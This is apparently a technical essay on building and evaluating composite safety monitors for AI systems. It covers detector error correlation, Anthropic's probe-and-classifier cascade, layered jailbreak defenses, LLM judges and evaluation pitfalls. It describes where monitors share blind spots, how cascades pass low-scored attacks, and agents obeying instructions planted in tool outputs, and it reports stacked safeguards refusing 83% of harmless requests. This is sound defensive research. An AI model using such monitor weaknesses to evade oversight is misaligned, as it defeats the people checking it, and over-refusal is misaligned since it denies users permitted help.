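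Germany's Federal Court of Justice took a narrower view of who can ask for an explanation when it sent four cases about older SCHUFA scores back to a lower court on 21 October 2026. Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil* reports that only people whose score decisively influenced a decision that harmed them have a right to one. To make this easier to prove, the court presumes such influence if a refusal came soon after SCHUFA sent the score. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, objects that people can now learn the weights only after they have been harmed, and expects other companies, including those that run fraud detection, to rely on the ruling.

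A new German rule on scoring took effect on 20 November. *Verbraucher aufgepasst*, a summary by the finance site finanzen.net, says agencies must explain the criteria that most influence a score where that score is decisive. Bitkom (2026), a German digital industry association, argued in February that the draft did not provide the legal certainty it was meant to create. *Schufa to update old credit scores under new data protection rules*, a UA.News article citing Der Spiegel, reports that the credit agency SCHUFA plans to give people an indicator of how well its older scores predict.

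Thuringia's data protection authority in Germany thinks the 2023 judgment applies beyond credit, for example to AI systems that select job applicants, according to Computer Weekly's *Scoring und Datenschutz*. Whether it would cover an AI safeguard depends largely on how seriously the decision affects someone. Holding back one email probably isn't significant enough, but cutting a freelancer off from a tool they need for work might be. The judgment may apply even when cases go to a human reviewer, if the reviewer almost always follows the score, although this would extend a ruling about a score that one company passed to another.

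None of this law requires separate signals. An operator can explain a weighted sum in the way the court suggested. If the recipient's domain had been familiar, the spreadsheet's metadata reading might have been 0.1 instead of 0.6, the score would have been 0.52, and the email would have gone out without its attachment. SCHUFA moved toward a score that is easier to explain in March 2026. Its new score uses 12 criteria instead of about 250 and gives points that consumers can add up themselves, according to Mondaq's *The 2026 SCHUFA Score Reforms And Implications For Financial Services Firms*. The older scores may remain in use until the end of 2028, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Bundesgerichtshof urteilt zu Transparenz beim alten Schufa-Score* (2026).

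Explanations also help attackers, who learn what to change next time. Reviewers can see the full list of reasons while the user sees a shorter one, but the shorter list makes it harder for the user to appeal.

### Rules make trade-offs too

Defenders of a single score reply that separate rules also weigh signals against each other, but less openly. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful and a company reviews any action with a signal whose likelihood ratio is at least 50. An action with one signal at 50 and nothing else unusual gets a review, although its probability of harm is only about 5%. Another action has four independent signals at 5 each, which multiply to a likelihood ratio of 625. Its probability of harm is about 38%, but it gets no review. The company is giving four moderate warnings less weight than one strong one, probably without meaning to.

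The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that, for a given false positive rate, no rule catches more harm than a threshold on the likelihood ratio of all the readings taken together. But the builder has to estimate that ratio, and with few harmful cases the estimate may be so poor that a simple rule works better.

A single number doesn't have to allow compensation. Divide each reading by its own limit. "Flag if any" then means that the largest ratio is at least 1, and "flag if all" means that the smallest is. Gosmar and Dahl used the largest ratio as their score when they reset Qwen's threshold, and the kind of attack with the largest ratio can also serve as the stated reason. For something between an average and a maximum, a builder can use a power mean:

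S = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + x₃ᵖ + x₄ᵖ) / 4)^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the plain average, and the stolen customer list scores 0.275. With p = 4, the list scores 0.67, enough for human review, and its score approaches 0.95 as p grows. Four readings of 0.5 score 0.5 for any p.

Boosted trees can learn a veto from past cases, but only if the harm has happened often enough to appear in them. For rare and very serious harms, somebody has to write the veto by hand. The drawback is that a veto applies regardless of context. For example, a rule that froze any agent with a z-score above 10 would have stopped the IT agent from changing the leaked passwords.

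A single score also doesn't show how to respond to the risk. A hijacked account and a request for help with a nerve agent could both score 0.8, but the account needs new login details, while the request should be refused. Separate signals can trigger different responses, provided that they identify the harm correctly. In Gosmar and Dahl's test, Gemma detected 44 of the 50 identity attacks but labelled only 8 of them as identity attacks and most of the others as prompt injections. A monitor that chose its response by label would have detected most of these attacks but usually given a response meant for a different kind of attack.

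## Whether the signals fail on different cases

In Gosmar and Dahl's test, adding the text patterns to Gemma caught no additional attacks, because Gemma alone already caught every attack that the patterns did. No choice of weights or voting rule could have changed that. A second signal helps catch harm only if it reacts to cases that the first one misses.

### The joint miss rate

Let p₁ and p₂ be the miss rates of two detectors, meaning the shares of harmful cases that each fails to flag. Under the "any" rule, harm gets through only when both miss it. The share of harmful cases that both miss is

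joint miss rate = p₁ × p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

where r is the error correlation. To measure r, run both detectors on the same harmful cases, write 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, and take the ordinary correlation between the two columns. The formula is exact.

Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of harmful actions. If their misses are independent, both detectors miss 1% of harmful actions, so out of 100, the second catches 9 of the 10 that the first misses. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, both miss 5.5%, and the second catches only 4 or 5 of those 10.

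The same formula works for false alarms under the "all" rule, with false positive rates in place of miss rates.

The joint miss rate is easier to interpret than r, because values of r are hard to compare across pairs of detectors. If one detector misses 10% of harmful cases and the other misses 30%, r cannot exceed 0.51, the value it reaches when the weaker detector misses everything the better one does. With r = 0.5, the second detector is therefore almost useless here, but it is useful in the first example.

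Two detectors can also have correlated errors without sharing any flaw. Suppose 90% of attacks are easy and each detector misses 2% of them, while 10% are hard and each detector misses 82% of those. If errors are independent within each group, each detector misses 10% of all attacks and 6.8% get past both, so the correlation between their errors (r) is 0.64. Replacing one of them with a different kind of detector would help only if the new one missed fewer of the hard attacks.

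The formula assumes yes-or-no outputs. A combined score can do a little better, because two readings that each fall just short of an alarm may together be enough to raise one. But if the signals overlap, combining them causes the double counting described earlier for likelihood ratios. Any fair test also has to hold the false positive rate fixed, because a combination can always catch more by flagging more.

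### Anthropic's probe and classifier

The most encouraging result comes from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which tested three detectors for conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One was an activation probe on Claude Sonnet 4. The other two were external classifiers, separate language models that read the conversation. The small one was built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the extra-small one was about a third of its size.

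The test set had about 7,000 exchanges in which human testers tried to extract harmful information, and none of the testers had contributed to the training data. Cunningham and colleagues set every threshold so that the detector or combination refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They combined detectors in pairs by taking a weighted average of their logits (scores on the log-odds scale).

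The probe and the small classifier together let through the fewest attacks, substantially fewer than either did alone. Combining the two external classifiers helped only modestly, even though that pair needs more compute. The rank correlation between scores was also higher for the two external classifiers than for the probe and the small classifier. The probe was trained on labels from another Anthropic classifier, but it evidently didn't just reproduce a classifier's scores, perhaps because it reads activations instead of text.

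The researchers chose the weight for each pair on the test set, which makes every combination look slightly better than it should. This probably matters little for the main result, because equal weights were close to the best for the probe and the small classifier. The rank correlation covers all the attacks, including the many that both detectors catch easily, so it is only indirect evidence of how often both miss the same attack. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did, a problem that can go unnoticed when the threshold is set on general conversations.

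The production version guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 and works as a cascade. The probe monitors every exchange, and when its score passes a threshold, the system calls the external classifier and computes

final score = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

Anthropic ran this as a shadow deployment for a month from 1 December 2025, scoring real traffic without acting on the scores. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. That 0.05% is a share of all queries, though Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents it as the refusal rate on harmless ones. Since most traffic is harmless, the false positive rate can't be much higher.

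A flag rate doesn't measure missed attacks. Anthropic relied on testers to find those, and they found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts against the new cascade. An earlier cascade, made of two external classifiers without a probe, had five in 569,000. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none almost half the time. The live tests are therefore compatible with the probe having made the system harder to break, but they don't show that it did. The new cascade needs only about an eighth of the compute.

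As in any cascade, an attack that the first detector scores very low never reaches the classifier. This is one reason to send the classifier 5.5% of traffic even though only 0.05% ends up flagged.

Results outside Anthropic are mixed. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) measured what activation probes add to other evidence in four settings, with thresholds meant to keep false alarms at 5%. Adding a probe to word-based features raised the share of high-stakes requests caught from 38% to 64%. When the task was to predict whether a model would refuse, and the other evidence included forecasts by a larger language model, adding a probe raised the share caught from 61% to 72%.

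Gao found no reliable gain from adding a probe to the other signals for agents. One test was to predict whether an agent would carry out instructions planted in a tool's output. Text features, metadata about the tools and a language model's forecasts caught 2 of the 38 cases where the agent did so, and adding the probe reduced that to 1. The remaining test, on a web agent, had too few harmless cases to set a threshold. These samples are too small to show that probes add nothing for agents, but Anthropic's result for weapons questions may not carry over to them.

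### Seven safeguards on two older models

The least encouraging result is from Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*. They tested seven safeguards around Vicuna 7B and Llama 2 7B, two open models from 2023:

- a filter for improbable text
- a statistic that looks for odd tokens
- a guard model that classifies prompts and responses
- two activation probes, on an early and a middle layer
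- a system prompt that encourages refusal
- a method that runs several slightly altered copies of a prompt and follows the majority

An automated attack tried to get answers to 100 harmful requests, with three independent runs for each safeguard.

Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three quantities that people tend to confuse. Shared vulnerability is whether the same harmful requests succeed against two safeguards when the attacker adapts to each one separately. Shared failure is whether two safeguards miss the same prompt, and only this is the r in the formula above. The residual is what gets through when an attacker adapts to the combined safeguards. Two safeguards can have high shared vulnerability and low shared failure, because a prompt adapted to one may be easy for the other to catch.

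Interpreting shared vulnerability requires knowing how much two runs of the attack agree when there are no safeguards. On Vicuna, the average correlation between such runs was 0.62. Among the fifteen pairs of safeguards that didn't include the guard model, correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Five exceeded 0.62, but by at most 0.026, which is within the spread of the three estimates averaged to get 0.62 (0.56 to 0.66). The six pairs with the guard model had correlations near zero, but the guard model stopped 97% of attacks, which left few failures to correlate. No pair's failures were distinguishably more correlated than those of two runs against the bare model.

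The safeguards still tended to fail on the same requests, but the experiment gives no grounds for attributing this to similarities in how they work. Much of the correlation came from the requests, since the model answers some harmful requests readily and others hardly ever. When Alotaibi and Ahmed controlled for how often each request succeeded against the undefended model, the average correlation among the fifteen pairs of safeguards fell from 0.585 to 0.171, a drop of 71%. A statistical model in which request difficulty was the only shared factor predicted a correlation of 0.487, or 83% of the observed figure.

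The correlations were also high because some safeguards almost never fired, and detectors that almost never fire will miss the same cases however different their designs are. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the adjustable thresholds to block 1% of ordinary instructions. At that setting, four of the seven safeguards blocked few or none of the same 800 attack prompts. The improbable-text filter and the early-layer probe blocked none, so their errors had a correlation of exactly 1. The other two blocked 7 and 30.

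More attacks got past the combined safeguards than the separate tests suggested. Tested individually, the six safeguards other than the guard model each let through between 65% and 75% of attacks. If their failures were independent, 14% of attacks would get past all six. In the separate tests, all six failed on 47% of the requests. When the attack adapted to the six together, 57% got through, only about 7 points better than the best single safeguard. None of the four pairs that Alotaibi and Ahmed assembled did better than its stronger member alone. The full stack of seven also refused 83% of harmless requests written to resemble harmful ones, compared with 8% for Vicuna without safeguards.

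A different kind of automated attack led to the same conclusion about the correlations but changed the ranking of the safeguards, because the guard model let through 19% of attacks instead of 3%. On Llama 2, the original attack succeeded on only about 15 of 100 requests, and the correlation between repeated runs varied from 0.17 to 0.50, which is too unstable to use as a baseline for comparing pairs.

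Alotaibi and Ahmed's findings are compatible with Anthropic's, because independence between detectors helps only when each detector works reasonably well against the attack in question. Anthropic's probe alone stopped all but about 1.4% of the attacks in its test set, and the small classifier did slightly better. Most of the seven safeguards in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study stopped almost nothing on Vicuna.

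### A second language model as the second opinion

Many builders would add a second language model, preferably from another company. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. On another set of questions, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong, but so did accurate models from different companies.

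This measure doesn't translate directly to a safeguard whose only answers are "harmful" and "harmless", because two models that are both wrong about a case always agree. Later studies measured how often models are wrong on the same case, which is what matters for such a safeguard.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it contradicts it. The correct label was the majority opinion of 100 people. On 1,000 items, the average error correlation between two models was 0.39. Kohli converts this into an effective number of independent judges:

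effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

An average over nine such judges is about as noisy as an average over 2.2 independent ones. As the number of judges grows, the equivalent number of independent judges approaches 1/r, where r is the correlation between the judges' errors, so even an unlimited number of similar models would be equivalent to fewer than three independent ones. When all nine judges gave the same label, it was wrong about one time in eleven.

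The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. On two further datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Kohli picked the best member using the same items that were used to compare it with the panel, which slightly favours that member. Weighting the judges by accuracy, or with Dawid and Skene's method, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. People also disagreed about many of these items, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings.

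More recent models seem to share more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers. On 400 pairs, each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the correlation was 0.60, and a majority vote of the three was right 68% of the time, slightly below their average individual accuracy of 71%.

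Using models from different companies made little difference to the correlation. On the 400 pairs, the average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. It was only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open one.

If we count the judges' errors as misses, the joint-miss formula shows how much that low correlation could help. Two leading models that are each wrong on 8% of cases, with r = 0.56, are both wrong on 4.8%. If a small model that is wrong on 34% of cases replaces one of them, with r = 0.07, both are wrong on only 3.6%. By this measure, the small model is the better second judge, even though it is much less accurate. But if it made errors as often on harmless cases, it would flag about a third of them, too many for most companies to let it raise alarms alone.

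A majority vote depends on the accuracy of the models as well as their independence. When Hossain and colleagues pooled six leading models with five small open ones, the vote was right on 91.5% of the 400 pairs, compared with 93.3% for a vote of GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On the safety dataset, the eleven-model vote did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

### Are metadata and history more independent?

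Metadata and behavioural history should be less likely to repeat a language model's mistakes, because they use different data. A misleading sentence in an email can fool two language models that both read it, but it doesn't change the age of the account. In the stolen-account example, only the content looked suspicious. If an account instead tried to open dozens of forbidden folders and then sent a bland email, its behavioural history would look suspicious while the content looked normal.

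However, signals that use different data don't always make independent errors. An attacker careful enough to write an innocent-looking request may also use an old account and work during office hours. Skill then has the same effect as difficulty did in the example with easy and hard attacks, making both signals miss the same people.

There is little direct evidence on whether the signals fail on different cases. In Gosmar and Dahl's 50 adversarial conversations, no attack escaped both the text patterns and the behavioural check. If their errors had been independent, about 5 attacks would have escaped both, so the error correlation is negative, at about −0.54. That favours combining the two signals, but the evidence is limited. Text patterns are a crude way to assess content compared with a language model, the conversations were constructed for the test, and the behavioural check raised many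 false alarms.

Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, compared a behavioural monitor with a language model acting as a judge. The monitor uses data about each step, such as the tool called, the delay and any errors, along with a crude numerical summary of the text. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, caught every run in which the agent drifted from its goal, but only 18% of the runs in which the agent had received corrupted content. The monitor caught all the runs with corrupted content.

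The difference is large, but the judge's rates come from only 161 prompts, and most of the failures in the study were faults that Dubey had inserted. These results don't show how well the monitor would detect someone trying to look normal. The monitor caught between none and half of the runs with other kinds of corrupted content. Its input also includes some information from the text, so the study doesn't test metadata alone.

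Gao's agent tests included metadata about tools but combined it with text features and forecasts, so its separate contribution is unknown. *SoK* (2023), a survey of content moderation for encrypted messages, called for research comparing the accuracy of metadata-based and content-based detection. Safeguard builders need a study that scores the same real attacks with account metadata, history and two language models, and reports how many attacks both signals in each pair missed. So far, the case for metadata rests more on the argument that it provides different data than on such measurements.

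A company could use its own past incidents to check whether its detectors miss different attacks, but the result will be misleading if it learned of those incidents only through the same detectors. Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of 1,000 attacks, with an error correlation of 0.5. Both catch 855 attacks, each alone catches 45, and both miss 55. The company will have 945 incidents on record, none of which both detectors missed. The correlation in its records will be about −0.05, so the detectors will seem to miss the same attacks slightly less often than independent detectors would. To get a realistic figure, the company needs attacks that it found some other way, such as through customer complaints, outside investigations or tests in which it planted the attacks itself.

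## How a gain over the best single signal is measured

A company that has collected attacks independently of its detectors can also use them to find out how much a composite score improves on the best signal in it. The answer depends heavily on the comparison. In this invented example, every threshold flags 1% of harmless actions:

| | Harmful actions caught |
|---|---|
| Metadata | 25% |
| Comparison with baseline | 40% |
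| Behavioural history | 55% |
| Model judgement | 80% |
| Composite risk score | 82% |

The composite beats metadata by 57 percentage points and the average signal by 32, but it beats model judgement by only 2. The 32-point figure is accurate but almost useless, because the company could get 30 of those points by using model judgement alone.

### A fair comparison

The main baseline should be the best single signal. A plain average of the signals is a useful second baseline, because if a meta-classifier only matches it, fitting the weights has not improved the result. The Whisper and Super Learner studies did not include a plain average.

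The builder should pick the best single signal before looking at the test results and tune its threshold as carefully as the composite's. The untuned Qwen in Gosmar and Dahl's test was too easy to beat. All the methods should then run at the same false positive rate on the same cases, with none of those cases used for training or tuning. The results should also report how much compute, delay and reviewers' time each method requires, because a 2-point gain may not justify doubling the delay.

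Citation checking shows how much these details matter. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, tested tools that look for invented or altered references in bibliographies. The task resembles a safeguard's in that problems are rare and a person has to check every flag. Their own tool, bibtex-updater, looks references up in databases, and their cascade passes the ones it can't settle to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which can do further lookups. These are the results on 606 false references and 513 genuine ones:

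| | False references caught | Genuine references flagged |
|---|---|---|
| bibtex-updater alone | 82.0% | 5.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 alone, without lookups | 91.6% | 16.1% |
| Cascade | 99.0% | 3.7% |

The cascade looks much better than either part, but its row and bibtex-updater's row treat undecided references differently. bibtex-updater leaves about 14% of references undecided, and its row counts them as genuine. The cascade's row counts as false any reference that neither stage could settle. The published rates imply that if bibtex-updater flagged every undecided reference, it too would catch about 99% of the false references, while flagging 14% or 15% of the genuine ones. The language model therefore helps mainly by clearing genuine references, and it catches few false ones that this simple rule would miss.

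The 3.7% is also odd because the second stage only receives references that the first stage left undecided, so it can't remove any of the first stage's false alarms. The rows must come from different runs or settings of bibtex-updater. Kim and colleagues developed the tool alongside the benchmark and sensibly exclude both it and the cascade from their ranking.

### Which measure answers which question

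| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Do harmful cases generally score above harmless ones? | AUROC |
| How much harm does the score catch if we can afford few false alarms? | Recall at a fixed, low false positive rate |
| What share of alerts will be genuine? | Precision at the real base rate |
| How close are the stated probabilities to the outcomes? | Brier score, with a calibration plot |
| Is the score worth using, given what errors cost? | Net benefit |

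Two scores can have the same AUROC even though only one of them is any use at a low false positive rate. Say score A puts 80% of harmful actions above every harmless one and scatters the other 20% at random among the harmless actions. Score B scatters all the harmful actions at random among the top fifth of the harmless ones. Both have the same AUROC:

- Score A: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90
- Score B: 1 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.90

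At a false positive rate of 0.1%, score A catches 80% of the harm and score B catches 0.5%. Among 100,000 actions, 100 of them harmful, each score raises about 100 false alarms, but A finds 80 harmful actions and B will often find none. At a false positive rate of 20%, B catches all the harm and A catches 84%, so B would make a good first stage for a cascade that can pass a fifth of its traffic to the next stage.

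Precision depends on the base rate, which in test sets rarely matches the rate in real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 48% of the false references in HALLMARK and 5% of the genuine ones. More than half of the references in that test are false, so about 92% of the model's flags were correct. Kim and colleagues consider 2% a realistic share of false references in papers submitted to conferences. At that base rate, only about 16% of the model's flags would be correct.

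F1 has the same problem. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored higher on HALLMARK than Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.73 against 0.63), although it flagged 70% of the genuine references. A tool that flagged every reference would have scored 0.70. At a base rate of 2%, Gemini's F1 would be about 0.24 and DeepSeek's about 0.05. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) criticises F1 because it ignores true negatives, the harmless cases that a model correctly does not flag. It recommends reporting AUROC, a calibration plot, net benefit, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for each outcome.

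Whether a combination scores higher can also depend on the measure. Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention with Statistics*, built detectors for answers that a supplied text does not support. A small language model reads the text and the answer, and a logistic regression uses the model's internal numbers to classify the answer. On the RAGTruth benchmark, a detector that combined two kinds of internal signal had an F1 of 0.637, compared with 0.623 for the best of nine language models acting as judges. But that judge had the higher AUROC, at 0.909 against 0.871.

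The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 for harm and 0 otherwise:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

A lower Brier score is better. *Assessing the performance of prediction models* (Steyerberg, Vickers and colleagues, 2010) lists it as a measure of overall performance, though people often treat it as a measure of calibration. It improves when either ranking or calibration improves, so a builder who wants to know about calibration also needs a calibration plot. When harm is rare, even a score that can't distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones can have a very low Brier score. If 0.1% of actions are harmful, a score that gives every action a probability of 0.001 has a Brier score of 0.000999. A composite with a Brier score of 0.0008 has reduced that by only about 20%.

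### Net benefit

None of the other measures in the table takes account of what errors cost. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, introduced a method for doing so that needs only the test data and a threshold probability t, the probability of harm at which someone would choose to act. For n cases,

net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

The last factor converts false alarms into the same unit as caught harm. *Decision curve analysis revisited* shows that it equals the loss from a false alarm divided by the gain from a correct flag. If a leak is as bad as 50 needless reviews, 50 false alarms cancel out one caught leak.

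The table applies this to the text and history detectors from the section on separate signals. It gives the net benefit per 100,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful, so a perfect detector would score 100.

| Policy | A leak costs 10 reviews | A leak costs 50 reviews | A leak costs 500 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text detector alone | −10 | 70 | 88 |
| Flag if any | −201 | 37 | 91 |
| Flag if all | 61 | 63 | 63 |
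| Review everything | −9,890 | −1,898 | −100 |
| Review nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Whether the second detector helps depends on how bad a leak is compared with a review. Flagging only when both detectors fire is best if a leak is less than about 36 times as bad as a review. The text detector alone is best between 36 and about 283 times, and flagging when either detector fires is best above that. People in one company may disagree about this ratio, so Vickers and Elkin's method plots net benefit over a range of thresholds as a decision curve.

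The bottom two rows matter because a company can review everything or nothing without a detector. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) describes a model as clinically harmful if, at some threshold, it does worse than the better of those two policies. In the first column, the text detector does worse than the better policy, despite a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%.

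Net benefit leaves out the cost of running the signals, but the builder can subtract it. If a needless review costs $5 and a leak costs $2,500, the "any" rule's net benefit per 100,000 actions is higher than that of the text detector alone by about 3 leaks, or $7,600. The company should pay no more than that to run the history detector on those actions.

### Net reclassification improvement

Medical researchers often use another measure, the net reclassification improvement (NRI), which *A confidence ellipse for the Net Reclassification Improvement* traces to a 2008 paper by Pencina and colleagues. It counts how many cases a new signal moves in the right direction:

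NRI = (share of harmful cases moved up − share moved down) + (share of harmless cases moved down − share moved up)

"Up" can mean into a higher risk category, or, in the category-free version, any increase in the score, however small.

With two categories, such as "review" and "don't review", the NRI equals the rise in recall minus the rise in the false positive rate. Moving from the text detector to the "any" rule raises recall by 7 points and the false positive rate by about 2, so the NRI is 0.05 and looks like an improvement. But if one leak is as bad as 50 reviews, net benefit falls from 70 to 37. The NRI weights a percentage point of harmless cases the same as a percentage point of harmful ones, although here the first is 999 actions and the second is 1.

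The category-free version has a worse flaw. Take any score and add 0.01 if it is above 0.5 and subtract 0.01 if it is below. This adds no information and leaves the ranking unchanged. If 80% of harmful cases and 10% of harmless ones were above 0.5, the NRI is

(0.8 − 0.2) + (0.9 − 0.1) = 1.4

out of a maximum of 2. An overfitted model can produce a similar effect by accident, because it often pushes predictions too far towards the extremes.

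*Net Reclassification Index* (Pepe, Janes and colleagues, 2013) reports a case in which adding a set of markers to a risk model lowered its AUROC by 0.012 on 9,581 validation records. The net reclassification index (NRI) was still positive, at 0.129 for the category-free version and 0.023 for the two-category version, both with p-values below 0.001. *The Net Reclassification Index (NRI)* (Pepe, Fan and colleagues, 2014) shows that the index is likely to be positive on a large test set even when the new marker carries no information. Untouched test data normally protect against overfitting, but they don't prevent this. *Net Reclassification Indices* (Kerr, Wang and colleagues) recommends reporting the improvement in net benefit instead if the reader needs a single number.

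### How many cases a claim needs

Even with a good measure, a gain can be luck. Say the best signal catches 80 of 100 harmful cases and the composite catches 86:

| | Composite catches | Composite misses |
|---|---|---|
| Best signal catches | 77 | 3 |
| Best signal misses | 9 | 11 |

Only the 12 cases on which the combined score and the best single signal differ are evidence of which is better. If neither were better, each of these cases would be equally likely to favour either one. The chance that the combined score would do better in at least 9 of the 12 would then be 299/4,096, or 7.3%. Doubling this to include an equally large lead for the single signal gives a p-value of about 0.15, which is weak evidence of a gain. The 95% interval for the improvement runs from roughly −1 to +13 points.

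The totals of 80 and 86 are not enough to calculate the p-value, because if the composite had gained 6 cases and lost none, the totals would be the same but the p-value would be 0.03. Doubling the test to 200 cases, with 18 gained and 6 lost, gives a p-value of 0.02. But at a base rate of 0.1%, a company would have to label about 200,000 ordinary actions to find 200 harmful ones, so most tests use made-up attacks.

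Demonstrating a low false positive rate also requires many harmless cases. If a detector raises no false alarms on n harmless cases, the upper 95% limit on its false positive rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For example, a detector with a true rate of 0.1% would get through 3,000 harmless cases without a false alarm about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A claim that the rate is below 0.1% therefore needs about 3,000 harmless cases with no false alarms, or about 4,700 with one. Gosmar and Dahl had 500 harmless messages, so even a perfect result would only have supported a rate below 0.6%. Repeated actions from one account count for less as evidence than the same number from separate accounts.

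For measures such as F1, researchers often use a paired bootstrap. They randomly draw cases from the test set, with replacement, to make a new set of the same size, then record the difference between the two methods' scores on it. They repeat this thousands of times. Kim and colleagues used 10,000 draws to compare Sonnet 4.6 with Claude Opus 4.7. Sonnet's F1 was 0.3 points higher (p = 0.74), and on a second set of references it was 1.8 points higher (p = 0.045). The researchers still declined to rank the two models, because Opus had been ahead when they ran the same test four months earlier.

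Running many tests also makes a false positive more likely. With 12 independent tests and no real gains, the chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 is 46%. Volodichev and colleagues tested whether attention features, which summarise how the small model weighs earlier words, improved detectors built on its other internal signals. They used three benchmarks and four model sizes, which made 12 tests for each addition. They applied the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 12, the next by 11, and so on. They also drew whole groups of related answers instead of single answers, because answers to the same question are not independent.

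After the correction, attention features significantly improved F1 in 6 of the 12 combinations of benchmark and model, and no addition significantly lowered it. One gain of 0.035 was significant (p = 0.03), but a larger gain of 0.044 was not (p = 0.20), probably because its benchmark had only 150 groups, compared with 546 for the smaller gain. The correction covers each of the four additions separately. Correcting for all 48 tests together would probably leave only five of the six improvements significant.

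### What each signal adds

An ablation measures how much one signal contributes. The builder can isolate the signal and see how well it does alone, or remove it and see how much the rest lose. The two methods often disagree, as they do for Volodichev and colleagues' smallest model on RAGTruth, where the full set of signals had an F1 of 0.621:

| Signals | F1 alone | F1 of the other two | Loss when removed |
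|---|---|---|---|
| Attention features | 0.573 | 0.614 | 0.007 |
| Hidden states (activations from a middle layer) | 0.557 | 0.566 | 0.055 |
| Word probabilities | 0.440 | 0.637 | −0.016 |

The attention features perform best alone, but removing them from the combination barely lowers performance, presumably because the other signals contain much of the same information. The test has only 150 groups, so several of these differences could be due to chance.

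Removing signals one at a time can hide the value of those that overlap. Suppose detectors A and B catch the same 80 of 100 attacks, and detector C catches 40, including 15 that the others miss. Flagging when any of them fires catches 95. Removing either A or B leaves the total at 95, but removing both lowers it to 40. Someone who looked only at the individual removals might conclude that A and B were both worthless and switch them off. C catches the fewest attacks on its own, yet it is the only detector whose individual removal lowers the total. The safest approach is to report how each detector performs alone and how the total changes without it, and also to remove overlapping detectors as a group.

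After removing a signal, the builder should refit the weights and reset the threshold. Otherwise the test measures how badly the old formula performs with a missing input, which is useful for planning for outages but exaggerates how much information the signal added.

### Leakage

Leakage means testing a score with information it would not have in use, and it can make every number in this section look too good. It often happens when actions from one session end up in both the training and test sets. As with the folds in stacking, the remedy is to keep all of an account's sessions in the same set.

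Near-copies cause the same problem. For the benchmark HaluBench, Volodichev and colleagues put two source texts in the same group if at least 30% of the five-word sequences in the shorter one also appeared in the other. In HALLMARK's hidden test set, 109 of the 244 false references are altered versions of genuine ones in the public data. Kim and colleagues disclose this and say the hidden set doesn't test performance on unseen papers.

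Tuning on the test set is another form of leakage. If a builder tried 20 sets of weights on 100 harmful cases, each set had a true recall of 80%, and the results varied independently, the best measured recall would be about 87%. Similar weights give similar results, so the real inflation would be smaller, but it could still exceed the 2-point gain in the first table. Thresholds shouldn't be tuned on the test set either, especially those for low false positive rates. With 3,000 harmless cases, a threshold for a false positive rate of 0.1% depends on about three of them.

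Labels can also leak into a signal when the same language model produces both. Suppose the model gets 10% of the test labels wrong and gives the same answers when it supplies the signal. That signal will appear to be 100% accurate, while an equally good detector with independent errors will match the labels on only 82% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The other signals will then seem to add nothing to the composite, and an ablation will appear to confirm this.

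Wrong labels can make false alarms count as correct, even when no detector produced the labels. Kim and colleagues found 27 real papers among the references they had labelled false in one of their sets. Sonnet had flagged 19 of them and Opus 8, and the old labels would have counted all of those flags as correct.

Metadata are especially prone to leakage because they can reveal how the dataset was built. If a company's testers attack from accounts they opened that week, while the harmless cases come from long-standing customers, account age will look like an almost perfect signal. Text length caused the same problem in HaluEval, a set of 10,000 answers in HaluBench. Its correct answers are mostly short names and its hallucinated ones mostly long sentences, so word count alone gives an AUROC of 0.970. Volodichev and colleagues kept only 1,108 of those answers, with equal numbers of correct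 and hallucinated ones at every length, and the AUROC for word count fell to 0.500.

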